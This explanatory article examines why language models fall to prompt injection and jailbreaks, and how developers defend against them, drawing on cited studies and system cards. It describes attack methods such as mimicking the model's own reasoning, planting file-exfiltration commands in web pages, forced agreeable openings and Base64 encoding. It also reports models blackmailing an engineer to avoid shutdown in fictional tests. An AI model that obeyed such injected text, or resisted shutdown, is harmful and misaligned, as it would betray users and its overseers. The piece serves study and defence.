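Suppose a restaurant's website openly and politely asks AI systems to summarise it favourably. Although this is a request and not a command, it is an adversarial prompt if the user wants a fair summary, because its author wrote it to get something else. The injection has worked if the model leaves out the bad reviews because of the request. If the model instead tells the user that the page contains such a request, it has treated the sentence as information.

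A workable test for an adversarial text is whether the user would object to the model acting on it if they knew about it. A page that boasts of the best pizza in town wants good publicity, but that doesn't make it adversarial, because the model can report the boast as a claim. An instruction addressed to the model isn't necessarily adversarial either. Most users would be glad of one that asks AI systems to quote prices with the service charge included.

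That test depends on what the user asked for. Someone who tells an agent to install a program by following the guide on a web page wants it to carry out the guide's commands. A model that never acted on anything it read couldn't do this task. The model should therefore give great weight to the source of a sentence, but it can't decide whether to obey from the source alone.

### Why databases could solve this problem

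Older software had a similar weakness and largely overcame it. Many websites store records in databases controlled by a language called SQL. A carelessly written website might take the surname a visitor types into a form and paste it into a database command. In an SQL injection, the visitor types something that the database reads partly as a surname and partly as a new command, which it then runs.

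The remedy is a parameterised query. The website first sends the command with a gap where the surname belongs, and the database interprets the command before it receives the surname. Whatever the visitor typed can then only fill the gap. If the visitor typed a command to delete every record, the database searches for a customer with that surname and finds no match.

David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, warns against expecting a similar remedy for language models. He is a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which published the article in December 2025. A database performs instructions and stores data, so engineers can enforce a separation between the two. In a language model, he writes, "there is only ever 'next token'". In his example, a recruiter asks a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a sentence in a CV telling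 the model to approve it. That sentence reaches the model in the same form as the recruiter's instructions.

David C also compares language models to what security engineers call a confused deputy, a program with special privileges that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable" and thinks prompt injection may never be fully prevented. He therefore advises organisations to limit what a deceived model can do, and not to use one where they can't tolerate the remaining risk. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, after many websites had adopted databases without protecting them, and he fears a similar wave as companies add language models to their products.

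His explanation has two parts. First, a single network processes every token in the same way, whoever wrote it. A model trained entirely by rewards would have the same weakness if it received its instructions and documents in one sequence. Second, the training objective makes a model more likely to respond to commands wherever they appear.

### What text prediction rewards

Pretraining text rarely has reliable labels for who wrote each part. A single web page may contain an article, a reader's comment, a quoted email and an advertisement. To predict the next token well, a model has to infer from wording and layout who is writing and what usually follows.

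Requests are among the most useful clues to what text comes next. Suppose that some posts on a forum ask for replies in French, and that 90% of those posts get one. A model that uses this clue gives a French reply a probability of 0.9, and its average loss on the choice of language is about 0.33. A model that ignores the request and gives French a probability of 0.05, its usual share of replies on the forum, has an average loss of about 2.70. The loss is the same whether or not the person making the request had any right to expect compliance.

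Post-training then adds role labels, which are special tokens that the company's software inserts and users can't type. But in ordinary training dialogues, text with the user label also sounds like a user, and text with the tool label looks like a web page or a file. The model can identify the role from either the label or the style of the text, so training does little to make it rely on the label. The two conflict mainly when someone puts a sentence that sounds like a user's on a web page, as attackers do.

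### Role probes

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell measured which clue has the most influence. They built role probes, which estimate from a model's internal activity whose text it is processing.

They made five copies of each passage of ordinary, non-conversational web text and labeled the copies as system, user, assistant, tool, and the model's own reasoning. As the model read each copy, they recorded the numbers that the network computed for each token. They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the label from those numbers. The probe calculates a weighted sum for each label and converts the five sums into probabilities. Because the five copies had identical wording, the probe could learn to distinguish them only by the label's effect on the recorded numbers.

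The researchers next applied the probe to a short conversation about gardening with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. With the correct labels, the probe assigned the model's reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. When they removed all the labels, the figure was 83%. When they labelled the whole conversation as user text, it was 85% again, with only a 2% probability of user text, so the style alone had the same effect as the label.

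The researchers repeated the test on four open-weight models with 200 real conversations, this time labeling the users' messages as tool output, which imitates a command planted on a web page. The probes still assigned a probability of 76–88% to the messages being user text, and never more than 20% to their being tool output.

A model can detect a genuine label and still misidentify the source of the text. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sentence's wording makes it 50 times as likely to come from a user as from a tool, while the label makes it ten times as likely to come from a tool. If the network treats the two as independent evidence and starts with even odds, the result is 50 to 10, or five to one, in favour of the user, which is a probability of 83%. To be safe, the label would have to outweigh any wording that an attacker could devise.

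### From role confusion to successful attacks

To test whether this role confusion causes harm, the researchers took 313 harmful requests from a standard test and added text written to resemble the model's own reasoning. They tried this attack on six OpenAI models from 2025. The bare requests and standard jailbreaks succeeded 0–4% of the time. With the added text, the success rate rose above 80% for the two gpt-oss models and o4-mini, and to 17–52% for the three GPT-5 models.

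When the researchers had another language model rephrase the added text, keeping its argument but removing the style of reasoning, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. The quality of the argument mattered much less, since plausible justifications succeeded 63% of the time and absurd ones 60%. If the model had evaluated the text as someone else's argument, quality should have mattered more than style.

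The probes could also predict which attacks would work before the model began its reply. The researchers sorted 626 attempts by how strongly the added text registered as the model's own reasoning. The success rate was 9% in the lowest group and 90% in the highest. Half of the attempts were the rephrased versions, so much of this rise may repeat the difference between 61% and 10%.

A second experiment avoids that problem. The researchers planted a command in web pages that an agent had to summarise, telling it to send a private file to an outside server. They kept the command the same, varied the text around it in 212 ways, and made 1,000 attempts. The success rate rose from 2% where the command registered least as user text to 70% where it registered most. The link between registering as user text and success remained after they allowed for the role that the surrounding text suggested.

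These results are strong evidence that role confusion contributes to prompt injection. The researchers also conclude that models which resist attacks have mostly memorised what known attacks look like, but the evidence for that is more limited. The probes require access to a model's internal numbers, so the researchers could use them only on open-weight models, with 20 to 120 billion parameters. They attacked GPT-5 but could not probe it. Nobody has published role probes of GPT-6 or a current Claude model, and either may now separate roles more cleanly.

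### Shortcuts in learning roles

An earlier ICML study, *The Illusion of Role Separation* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), shows how a model can appear to have learned roles without doing so. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on examples designed to teach it which instructions have priority. They then gave it a system message with rules for when to refuse, and added an instruction to drop those rules. In some tests they put the added instruction in the user's message, where the model should ignore it, and in others they put it in the system message, where it carried the developer's authority.

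| Model | Refused, instruction in user message | Refused, instruction in system message |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 before this training | 100% | 74% |
| GPT-3.5 after this training | 99.8% | 99.2% |

After the training, the model was less sensitive to roles and refused almost regardless of who had lifted the limits. Ordinary security tests would have missed this because they put the hostile instruction only in the user's message, where the model scored 99.8%.

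To see what models learn instead, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on about 2,300 harmless examples, then tested it on attacks. Its resistance to one set of attacks rose from 10% to 90%. But when they swapped the contents of the system and user messages in harmless examples, the model's answers hardly changed. It had learned to treat certain tasks, such as checking grammar, as instructions, whichever message contained them. Adding swapped examples to the training data largely corrected this, and resistance to another set of attacks rose from 33% to 96%.

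Despite their improved scores, the models were using a second shortcut, treating the text nearest the beginning as the privileged instruction. Many companies open their system messages with general remarks about being a helpful assistant. When the researchers put such remarks before the main instruction, accuracy on a simple password-checking task fell from 100% to below 50%. They got a similar effect by changing only the numbers that encode each token's position, so the drop was caused by the instruction's distance from the beginning, not by the content of the remarks.

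The role probes later showed the same tendency in the models' internal representations. Tokens registered less as system text the further they were from the start, and adding system labels made no difference. Wang and colleagues suspect that the usual format marks role boundaries too faintly, so a model fits its training examples using whatever other clue is available. The models in their study are old and mostly small, but their test of moving one instruction between two roles would be just as informative on a new model.

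### Attack success rates in 2026

OpenAI now measures prompt injection with GPT-Red, a model it trained to attack other models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), GPT-Red controls a single message in each attempt, and the score is the share of attempts that succeed. Direct tests put the attack in the user's message, while indirect tests deliver it to an agent through outside tools and content.

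For GPT-5.6 Sol, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives success rates of about 0.05% for direct attacks and 3.77% for indirect ones, which means that about 99.95% and 96.23% failed. The GPT-6 Astra card reports that 99.99% of direct attacks and 99.79% of indirect attacks on that model failed. OpenAI released its next results on 7 October in *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). 鲍's article for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, reports that 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect attacks failed against GPT-6 Sol, which paying ChatGPT users received. For GPT-6 Luna, the free version, the figures are 99.79% and 95.80%.

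| Model | Direct attacks that succeed | Indirect attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 0.05% | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.01% | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.01% | 2.87% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.21% | 4.20% |

Indirect attacks succeed far more often for every model, although the two tests use different tasks and are not equally hard. The newest model in a family isn't always the safest. TechRepublic reports 2.94% for GPT-5.6 Luna, so the free model became slightly easier to attack if OpenAI used the same version of the test in October. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, so the models in the table are no longer the company's latest.

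All these figures measure resistance to one attacker, GPT-Red. OpenAI also used GPT-Red to generate training material for GPT-5.6 and continued the approach for Astra, so an outside test is valuable. The security company Gray Swan tried 1,810 attacks from its competitions on Astra with safeguards switched on. The attacks tried to make agents steal or destroy data, damage systems or spend money without permission. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5%, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

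This measure is easy to confuse with a rate per attempt. ctsd's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an article by a German IT consultancy, describes the 8.5% as the share of cases in which Astra fails, and gives 4.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The rate for a single attempt is at most the rate over 15 attempts, but it can't be calculated from that figure alone. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, 8.5% over 15 attempts would mean about 0.6% for each. If the attacks always worked in 8.5% of scenarios and never in the rest, the single-attempt rate would also be 8.5%.

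### A hundred hostile pages

The same uncertainty affects anyone who wants to turn a success rate into a risk. GPT-6 Sol's rate for indirect attacks is close to 3%. If an agent reads n hostile pages, and each has an independent probability p of taking control of it, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 3% and n at 100, the chance that at least one page succeeds is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%. This assumes that the pages succeed or fail independently. If all 100 pages carried copies of one attack, and 3% of attacks always worked while the rest never did, the chance would be only 3%. Both cases average three successful pages per session, but in the second, all 100 pages succeed in 3% of sessions and none succeed in the rest.

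| Model | At least one success in 10 hostile pages | In 100 hostile pages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2% | 19% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 25% | 95% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 35% | 99% |

The table assumes independent attacks as good as GPT-Red's, so it is closer to a worst case than to a forecast. Most pages are not hostile. If one page in 1,000 were, an agent would have to read about 10,000 pages to encounter ten hostile ones.

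Real attempts seem to be far from independent. SuperAlign, in a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, reports that a single attack on the model as a desktop agent without extra safeguards succeeded about 18% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would pass 95% by the 16th attempt, and success would be nearly certain by the 200th. The reported figure after 200 attempts is nearly 80%. Evidently, attacks in some situations fail almost however often they are repeated, while in others they succeed early. Repeated attempts still more than quadrupled the success rate, which stayed above 50% with safeguards on.

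OpenAI tested its always-on agents, called dots, by sending them 16,600 attack emails written by GPT-Red, and none succeeded. If the emails were independent trials, this would show with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 0.02%. But they arrived in 100 batches of 166, mixed with harmless messages, and an agent that has just flagged several suspicious emails may be more likely to flag the next. If each batch counts as one trial, the result shows only that the chance of a batch containing at least one success is below about 3%, at the same confidence level.

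### Fixed tests and skilled testers

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* cites 2025 work by Nasr and colleagues in which human testers and adaptive attacks approached a 100% success rate against models with nearly perfect scores on standard tests.

Fixed tests and human testers get different results partly because a fixed test usually reports the average over single attempts, whereas a human tester keeps trying until something works. If a model fails 3% of the time, it scores 97% on the fixed test, but someone who makes 100 sufficiently different attempts will probably break it. OpenAI accounts for this in its jailbreak tests by counting a model as successful at a given number of attempts only if it gives no harmful help in any of them.

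People also learn from each refusal and change their approach, while the attacks in a fixed test stay the same as models improve. On one of OpenAI's fixed sets, which plants instructions in the output of connected services, robustness rose from 64.9% for GPT-5.1 to 100% for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-Red still succeeded in 3.77% of its indirect attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has since retired the fixed set because it had become too easy for recent models. Gray Swan's 1,810 attacks have a similar limitation. They date from the first half of 2026, so nobody could have adapted them to Astra, which came out in September.

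The programmer Simon Willison describes a challenge in which people emailed an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 to try to make it reveal a secret. None of the 6,000 attempts succeeded. Attackers could often control the same model when it ran as a desktop agent, so the setting can matter as much as the model. The email agent had simple, explicit instructions never to reveal credentials or run commands because of an email. Willison concludes that developers' training has made injection much harder, but he still advises against using a model where a successful attack could do irreversible damage.

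OpenAI's tests of dots used both methods. GPT-Red failed with the 16,600 emails and with another 2,638 attempts in which it revised its attack after each failure. Human testers, who posed as colleagues, shops and other automated agents, also failed with hidden instructions and hostile attachments. But they found weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive information and in when dots asked the user for confirmation, and OpenAI changed its confirmation rules to address these. The attacks that remained possible usually needed considerable preparation and either a very permissive user or advanced techniques across several services.

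## Why safety training leaves older behaviour within reach of a prompt

A model that refuses to explain how to make a weapon may still have learned how from its pretraining text. Post-training makes the refusal likely, but it usually leaves the information in place and can't cover every wording of the question, so a different wording may still get an answer. Jailbreaks are ways around trained refusals, so they don't apply to base models, which have none.

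### Conflicting goals and uneven coverage

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two causes that later papers still take as their starting point. The first is that a prompt can set an assistant's goals against each other. Developers train the assistant to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. One attack told the model to begin its reply with a cheerful, agreeable phrase. That instruction is harmless, and post-training penalises a model for refusing harmless instructions. Once the reply has begun that way, a refusal is an unlikely continuation, because people who open with enthusiasm rarely go on to decline. The opening constrains the rest of the reply, much as it does for a model that has already answered "No" when asked whether 7,919 is prime.

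The other cause is that safety training covers fewer kinds of text than pretraining. GPT-4 had learned to read Base64, a code that represents data as letters and digits, but its safety training probably included few or no requests in Base64. The model could therefore understand an encoded request without having learned to refuse it.

Wei and colleagues tried 32 harmful requests, taken or adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety tests, on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. These are some of the results for GPT-4:

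| Form of the request | GPT-4 complied |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 3% |
| With an order to begin agreeably | 22% |
| With an order to begin with "Hello!" | 6% |
| With rules against the usual wording of refusals | 25% |
| With the same rules reversed | 0% |
| In Base64, with a reply in Base64 | 34% |
| In Base64, with no order to encode the reply | 9% |
| With the strongest combination of methods | 94% |

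The comparison with "Hello!" supports the idea of conflicting goals, because telling the model to begin with a particular word made little difference unless the word implied agreement. The Base64 results fit the idea of uneven coverage less well. If unfamiliar input were the whole explanation, encoding only the request should have worked almost as well as encoding both the request and the reply.

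On both models, every request succeeded with at least one of 28 attacks. Claude v1.3 resisted all the role-play attacks, apparently because Anthropic had trained it against them, but it also refused a harmless question in the same format, and other attacks still worked on it. These models are more than three years old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones.

Wei and colleagues argue that larger models will not solve either problem. A common form of reinforcement learning penalises a model for moving too far from the base model, so the conflict between safety and plausible text is built into the training objective. Greater ability can also create new weaknesses. For example, Base64 attacks rarely worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo because it usually couldn't decode them. They conclude that a safeguard has to be about as capable as the model it protects, since a filter can't block a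 request it can't decode.

Their evidence is indirect, because they couldn't inspect either company's training data. Uneven coverage is also an easy explanation to give once an attack has succeeded. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls the two causes a hypothesis and describes the exact reasons for these failures as poorly understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) sets a more demanding test by predicting in advance that methods a model resists one at a time should succeed in combination, because the combination falls outside the model's safety training. The results support this prediction.

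### A model as a mixture of sources

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, offer a mathematical account of why rare behaviour stays within reach. They treat a model as a mixture of two sources of text, one well behaved and one badly behaved:

P(text) = α × P₋(text) + (1 − α) × P₊(text)

P₋ is the badly behaved source, P₊ is the well-behaved one, and α is the weight of the bad source before anyone has typed a prompt. Safety training makes α small. A prompt then changes the weights, because it is evidence about which source is producing the text:

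odds after the prompt = odds before × P₋(prompt) / P₊(prompt)

This is Bayes' rule again, and the next-token objective rewards a model for applying it, because inferring who is writing improves its predictions.

Suppose the odds start at 10,000 to 1 against the bad source, and each sentence of the prompt is ten times as likely under the bad source as under the good source.

| Sentences in the prompt | Odds, bad source to good | Weight of the bad source |
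|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 10,000 | 0.01% |
| 2 | 1 to 100 | 1% |
| 3 | 1 to 10 | 9% |
| 4 | even | 50% |
| 5 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 6 | 100 to 1 | 99% |

Four sentences bring the odds to even, and two more put the bad source almost wholly in control.

The main theorem generalises this example. It scores behaviour from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) and assumes that the bad source's average score never rises above some negative number γ. Some prompt will then bring the whole model's average score below γ + ε, where ε is as small a margin as the attacker likes. The number of sentences needed is at most

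(ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4) / β

where β is the least evidence for the bad source that a sentence drawn from it adds on average, measured as the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio. In the example, β is ln 10, or about 2.30. With ε at 0.1, the formula gives 5.6, so six sentences are enough.

Because the length depends on the logarithm of α, making the bad source a million times rarer would add only six sentences in this example. The guarantee disappears only if α is zero. If a developer samples 100 replies and releases the best behaved, the attacker needs only two more sentences. A protective instruction at the start of the input helps more, because the guaranteed length grows in proportion to the length of the instruction. Refusals earlier in a conversation also help, since they are evidence for the good source.

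The theorem may not apply to real models, because they may not be mixtures of the required kind. Anyone can write any probability distribution as a weighted sum of two others, so the first equation holds for every model. The proof also assumes that the two sources stay distinguishable however long the prompt becomes, and that the bad source keeps behaving badly whatever the prompt contains. Post-training might instead teach a model to refuse more firmly as hostile text accumulates, in which case its replies would not follow the table. Wolf and colleagues leave the question of how far real models divide in this way to future work.

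The proof constructs its prompt by sampling from the bad source, but no attacker can extract that source from a real model. The researchers therefore fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B Chat to express disagreeable attitudes and used it as a stand-in. They fed the copy's sentences to the original model, which began to express the same attitudes after about three sentences, close to the length they had estimated from the theory. The model's default safety instruction delayed the change by about one sentence. The result shows that text from an ill-behaved source can draw a trained model towards the same behaviour. But a fine-tuned copy is not a component of the original, and a disagreeable attitude is much milder than what developers most want a model to refuse.

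In the same measurements, the chat model's β was about five times the base model's. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that safety training makes bad behaviour rarer but more distinct, and so easier for a prompt to single out.

### Safety training that acts on the first few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, looked for the place in a reply where safety training has its effect. They took 330 harmful requests, had a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo write a harmful answer to each, and fed the requests and answers to pairs of models. Each pair was a base model and its safety-trained version, from Meta's Llama 2 family or Google's Gemma. At every token of the harmful answer, they compared the two models' probabilities for the next token using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

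D = Σ p × ln(p / q)

Here p is the safety-trained model's probability for a token, q is the base model's, and the sum runs over all tokens. If the safety-trained model begins a reply with "I" 98% of the time and "Sure" 2% of the time, while the base model's figures are 10% and 90%, D is about 2.16. If both models give the same probabilities at a later position, D is zero there.

The divergence between the models before and after safety training was large for the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards. The training had therefore changed how the models began a reply far more than how they continued a harmful one.

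Starting a reply with a refusal is nearly enough by itself to prevent a harmful answer. The safety-trained Llama model began 96% of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When the researchers made the base model, which had no safety training, start with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. It had learned from ordinary text that people who refuse a request this way don't then fulfil it.

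Safety training can teach a model to begin with a refusal without teaching it to recover from a harmful opening, and the usual methods do little to prevent this. People who write example replies don't start a harmful answer and then break off to refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to begin with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it has almost no chance to learn how to recover from one.

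Qi and colleagues tried to supply the missing practice. They wrote 256 examples in which a harmful answer begins and then gives way to a refusal, after anything up to 100 tokens, and fine-tuned the Llama chat model on these together with ordinary requests. The divergence from the base model then extended much further into the reply, and attacks succeeded less often:

| Attack | Success before | Success after |
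|---|---|---|
| Attacker supplies the first 5 tokens of a harmful reply | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Attacker supplies the first 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Machine-optimised string | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Repeated sampling at varied settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The extra training reduced general quality only slightly. Judges preferred the new version to an older OpenAI model 49.5% of the time, compared with 51.8% for the original. The improvement in the first two rows is unsurprising because the new examples imitate those attacks. The other rows are a better test of whether the training carries over to different attacks, and the results are mixed, since machine-optimised strings still worked about half as often as before.

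A separate experiment also suggests that safety training depends on the opening tokens of a reply. Fine-tuning the Llama chat model on 100 harmful examples raised its rate of harmful replies from 1.5% to 88.9%. When the researchers limited how far fine-tuning could shift the probabilities of the first five tokens, the rate rose to only 4.6%.

Later work has mostly adopted the finding without retesting it. *ShallowDefend* (2026) cites Qi and colleagues for the concentration on early tokens, treats it as established, and measures a model trained differently. That model assesses the request before it reaches an explicit decision token, and the divergence is spread across the assessment and peaks near the decision. This shows that the pattern depends on the training method and that developers can change it, but not how current commercial models behave. Many of those reason at length before replying,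 so the first words of the visible answer may matter less than they did in Llama 2.

### Examples in the prompt

A language model can learn a task from examples in its input without any change to its weights. If the input lists several English words, each followed by its French translation, and ends with another English word, the most probable continuation is that word's French translation. Next-token training rewards this because a document that begins with a pattern usually continues it.

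Developers once relied on this effect to make assistants. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes how researchers in 2021 placed fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before a user's question. A base model continued in the same manner because the examples had made helpful replies the most probable continuation.

If the input shows an assistant repeatedly answering questions it ought to refuse, each exchange is evidence that this assistant answers such questions. In the mixture account, post-training sets the starting odds that the assistant will answer, and each example multiplies those odds, so a long enough series could outweigh the training. The effect ends with the conversation because the model itself hasn't changed. Examples made up by a user should count for less than the model's own earlier replies, but a model that identifies speakers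 more by style than by role labels may treat both alike.

Removing a model's ability to imitate examples in its prompt would make it much less useful. A company may, for instance, show its assistant three sample letters so that it writes a fourth in the same style. Post-training has to teach the model to copy the style of examples while ignoring what they imply about its rules, a distinction that is much harder to cover with training data than a list of forbidden topics.

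### The assistant as one character among many

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic develop the idea of mixed sources into a broader account of what an assistant is. In their account, a base model has to learn how people and machines of many kinds would continue speaking in order to predict novels, speeches and forum arguments. Post-training then selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant. Marks and colleagues credit the idea to several earlier writers, including Andreas (2022) and Shanahan and colleagues (2023).

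On this account, a jailbreak that asks the model to play a villain makes a different character more probable. Similarly, a reply that opens agreeably implies a character who will help, and the model continues as that character would.

The best evidence comes from training that unexpectedly changes other behaviour. When researchers fine-tuned models to insert security flaws into code that users had asked for in good faith, the models also began to express wishes to harm people. Someone who secretly sabotages a customer's program is more likely than most to be malicious. The same code did not have this effect when the training prompts explicitly asked for it to be insecure, because writing it was then only a sign of following instructions.

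In another experiment, researchers trained a model on many descriptions of an assistant, called Pangolin, that answers in German. The model answered in German when told to respond as Pangolin, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. Measurements inside models also suggest that the Assistant reuses character representations formed in pretraining. Marks and colleagues caution that current methods may simply find reused representations more easily than those that post-training creates from scratch.

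Machine-optimised strings are harder to explain, because a run of misplaced brackets and unrelated words gives no reason to think the speaker has become more willing to help with a crime. Marks and colleagues reply that such strings exploit faults in the network that distort its portrayal of the Assistant, much as a drunken author might write a character badly. They add that many of these strings are optimised to produce an agreeable opening, and that the character account then predicts the rest of the response. This is plausible, but it makes the theory difficult to refute, because any behaviour that doesn't suit the character can be attributed to a fault in the network.

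Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is, and there is a deeper disagreement about what it leaves out. Some critics picture the network as an alien creature wearing a mask, with its own aims that it pursues by playing the Assistant. Others compare it to an operating system that runs the character and has no aims. Characters also may not be a fixed set to choose from. People work out who they are partly by reflecting on what they have done, and a model with a record of its past actions might do the same and arrive at a character that no training text describes.

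### How far safety training carries over

If post-training shapes the Assistant's behaviour only in the situations it included, a new situation may bring back older patterns without any attack. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues argue in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) that this happened to Anthropic's Claude 4 models. In tests with fictional scenarios, these models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Nearly all of their safety training had consisted of conversations without tools, but in the tests they acted as agents that could read and send email. Kutasov and colleagues think the models treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as they would expect an AI in such a story to behave. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

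Researchers trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting temptations very similar to those in the tests, but its rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%. With nearly three times as much of this material, it fell to about 1%.

Training on about 3 million tokens of a different task worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of examples that resembled the tests, and the resulting model also did better on a broader assessment of its conduct. In this task, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice, so the model never has to resist a temptation itself. The quality of the advice was crucial. When the researchers skipped the step where Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave),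 the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

They also returned to the pretraining format, training a base model on documents about the constitution and stories of AIs behaving well, and then on ordinary conversations. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a smaller model, the benefits of such documents survived later reinforcement learning.

These results fit the idea that gaps in safety training expose expectations learned in pretraining, but they don't prove it. The stories might help simply because they teach good conduct, whatever caused the bad conduct. The experiments also come from one company, mainly used its small and mid-sized models, and measured behaviour in fictional dilemmas rather than resistance to jailbreaks. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why some of the methods work.

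A more recent post from the same company, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026), is less encouraging. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He says his team is now focusing on current safety problems partly because of recent incidents, including cyberattacks by AI systems on real people and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. The post sets out research priorities, not experimental results, so it gives no rate to compare with those in "Teaching Claude Why". The two are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues also found that training on close copies of a test could nearly eliminate the failure on that test without doing the same elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but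 in situations unlike its training data it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

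## Defences against adversarial prompts

Developers can train a model to resist adversarial prompts, keep dangerous material away from the model or its users, or design the surrounding system so that a deceived model can do little harm. Further training and leaving material out of the training data both change what the model learns. Classifiers and limits on the system compensate for the model's weaknesses without removing them.

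### Ranking instructions by source

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, proposed training models to follow a ranking of roles, like the one OpenAI now uses. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the rule in terms of a set of permitted responses. The set starts with every possible response and shrinks with each message, from the highest rank to the lowest:

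permitted after the message = permitted before ∩ responses that satisfy the message

The symbol ∩ means that only responses in both sets remain. If none would remain, the model should ignore the message. Suppose the system message forbids revealing a PIN. If the user asks for a reply in Spanish, many responses satisfy both messages, so the model should reply in Spanish. If the user asks for the PIN, no response satisfies both, so the model should ignore the request.

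Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo in this behaviour with two kinds of example. For compatible instructions, they split a request for a 20-line poem in Spanish into parts, placed the parts in messages of different rank, and trained the model to write the poem as if it had received the whole request at once. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to answer as it would have without seeing the lower-ranked instruction. Resistance to jailbreaks rose by more than 30%, even though the training examples included no jailbreaks. However, the model also refused or ignored some harmless requests.

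In these examples, every instruction on a web page counted as hostile. That rule makes training data easy to produce, but it is wrong for an agent whose user wants it to install a program by following an online guide.

Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5 mini with reinforcement learning on simple tasks that a short program can grade, such as keeping a password secret. During training, another model wrote each conflicting message, tried it on the current version of GPT-5 mini and revised it, so the attacks adapted as the target improved. Some tasks were harmless requests that looked forbidden, and refusing those counted as a failure. Training without these tasks raised resistance to attacks from 94.1% to 95.7% but lowered the model's helpfulness score on sensitive conversations from 0.77 to 0.61.

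With all the tasks included, average resistance across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Chat quality fell a little. Judges preferred the original model to OpenAI's older o1 71% of the time, and the new version to o1 66% of the time. The researchers also paid 127 people to attack the models, offered a bounty for success, and let them revise their attacks as often as they liked.

| Target | Average attempts per task | Tasks on which the attacker succeeded |
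|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 33 | 36.2% |
| After the training | 52 | 11.7% |
| After the training, with a monitor | 43 | 7.1% |

The monitor is a second copy of the trained model that reads the conversation and blocks replies that break the ranking. Because it is a copy, it probably shares some of the first model's weaknesses. Even without that problem, a ranking helps only if the model correctly identifies who wrote each instruction, and the role probes suggest that models often judge this by the style of the text.

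### Training on collected attacks

In adversarial training, developers collect attacks that work and train the model to complete the user's task despite them. A program usually writes the attacks, because people can't write enough. A program whose attacks succeed more often would seem to provide better training material.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *PIPETTE* with two published attack programs, PISmith and RL-Hammer. Against Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, PISmith succeeded on 69% of 560 practice tasks and produced 7,132 working injections. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and produced 4,282. The researchers trained separate copies of the model on each collection and attacked them in three ways that neither copy had seen. They did the same with Llama 3.1 8B, and tried both reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning. The table gives the highest success rate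 among the three attacks.

| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning | 15.0% | 12.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised fine-tuning | 15.0% | 20.0% |

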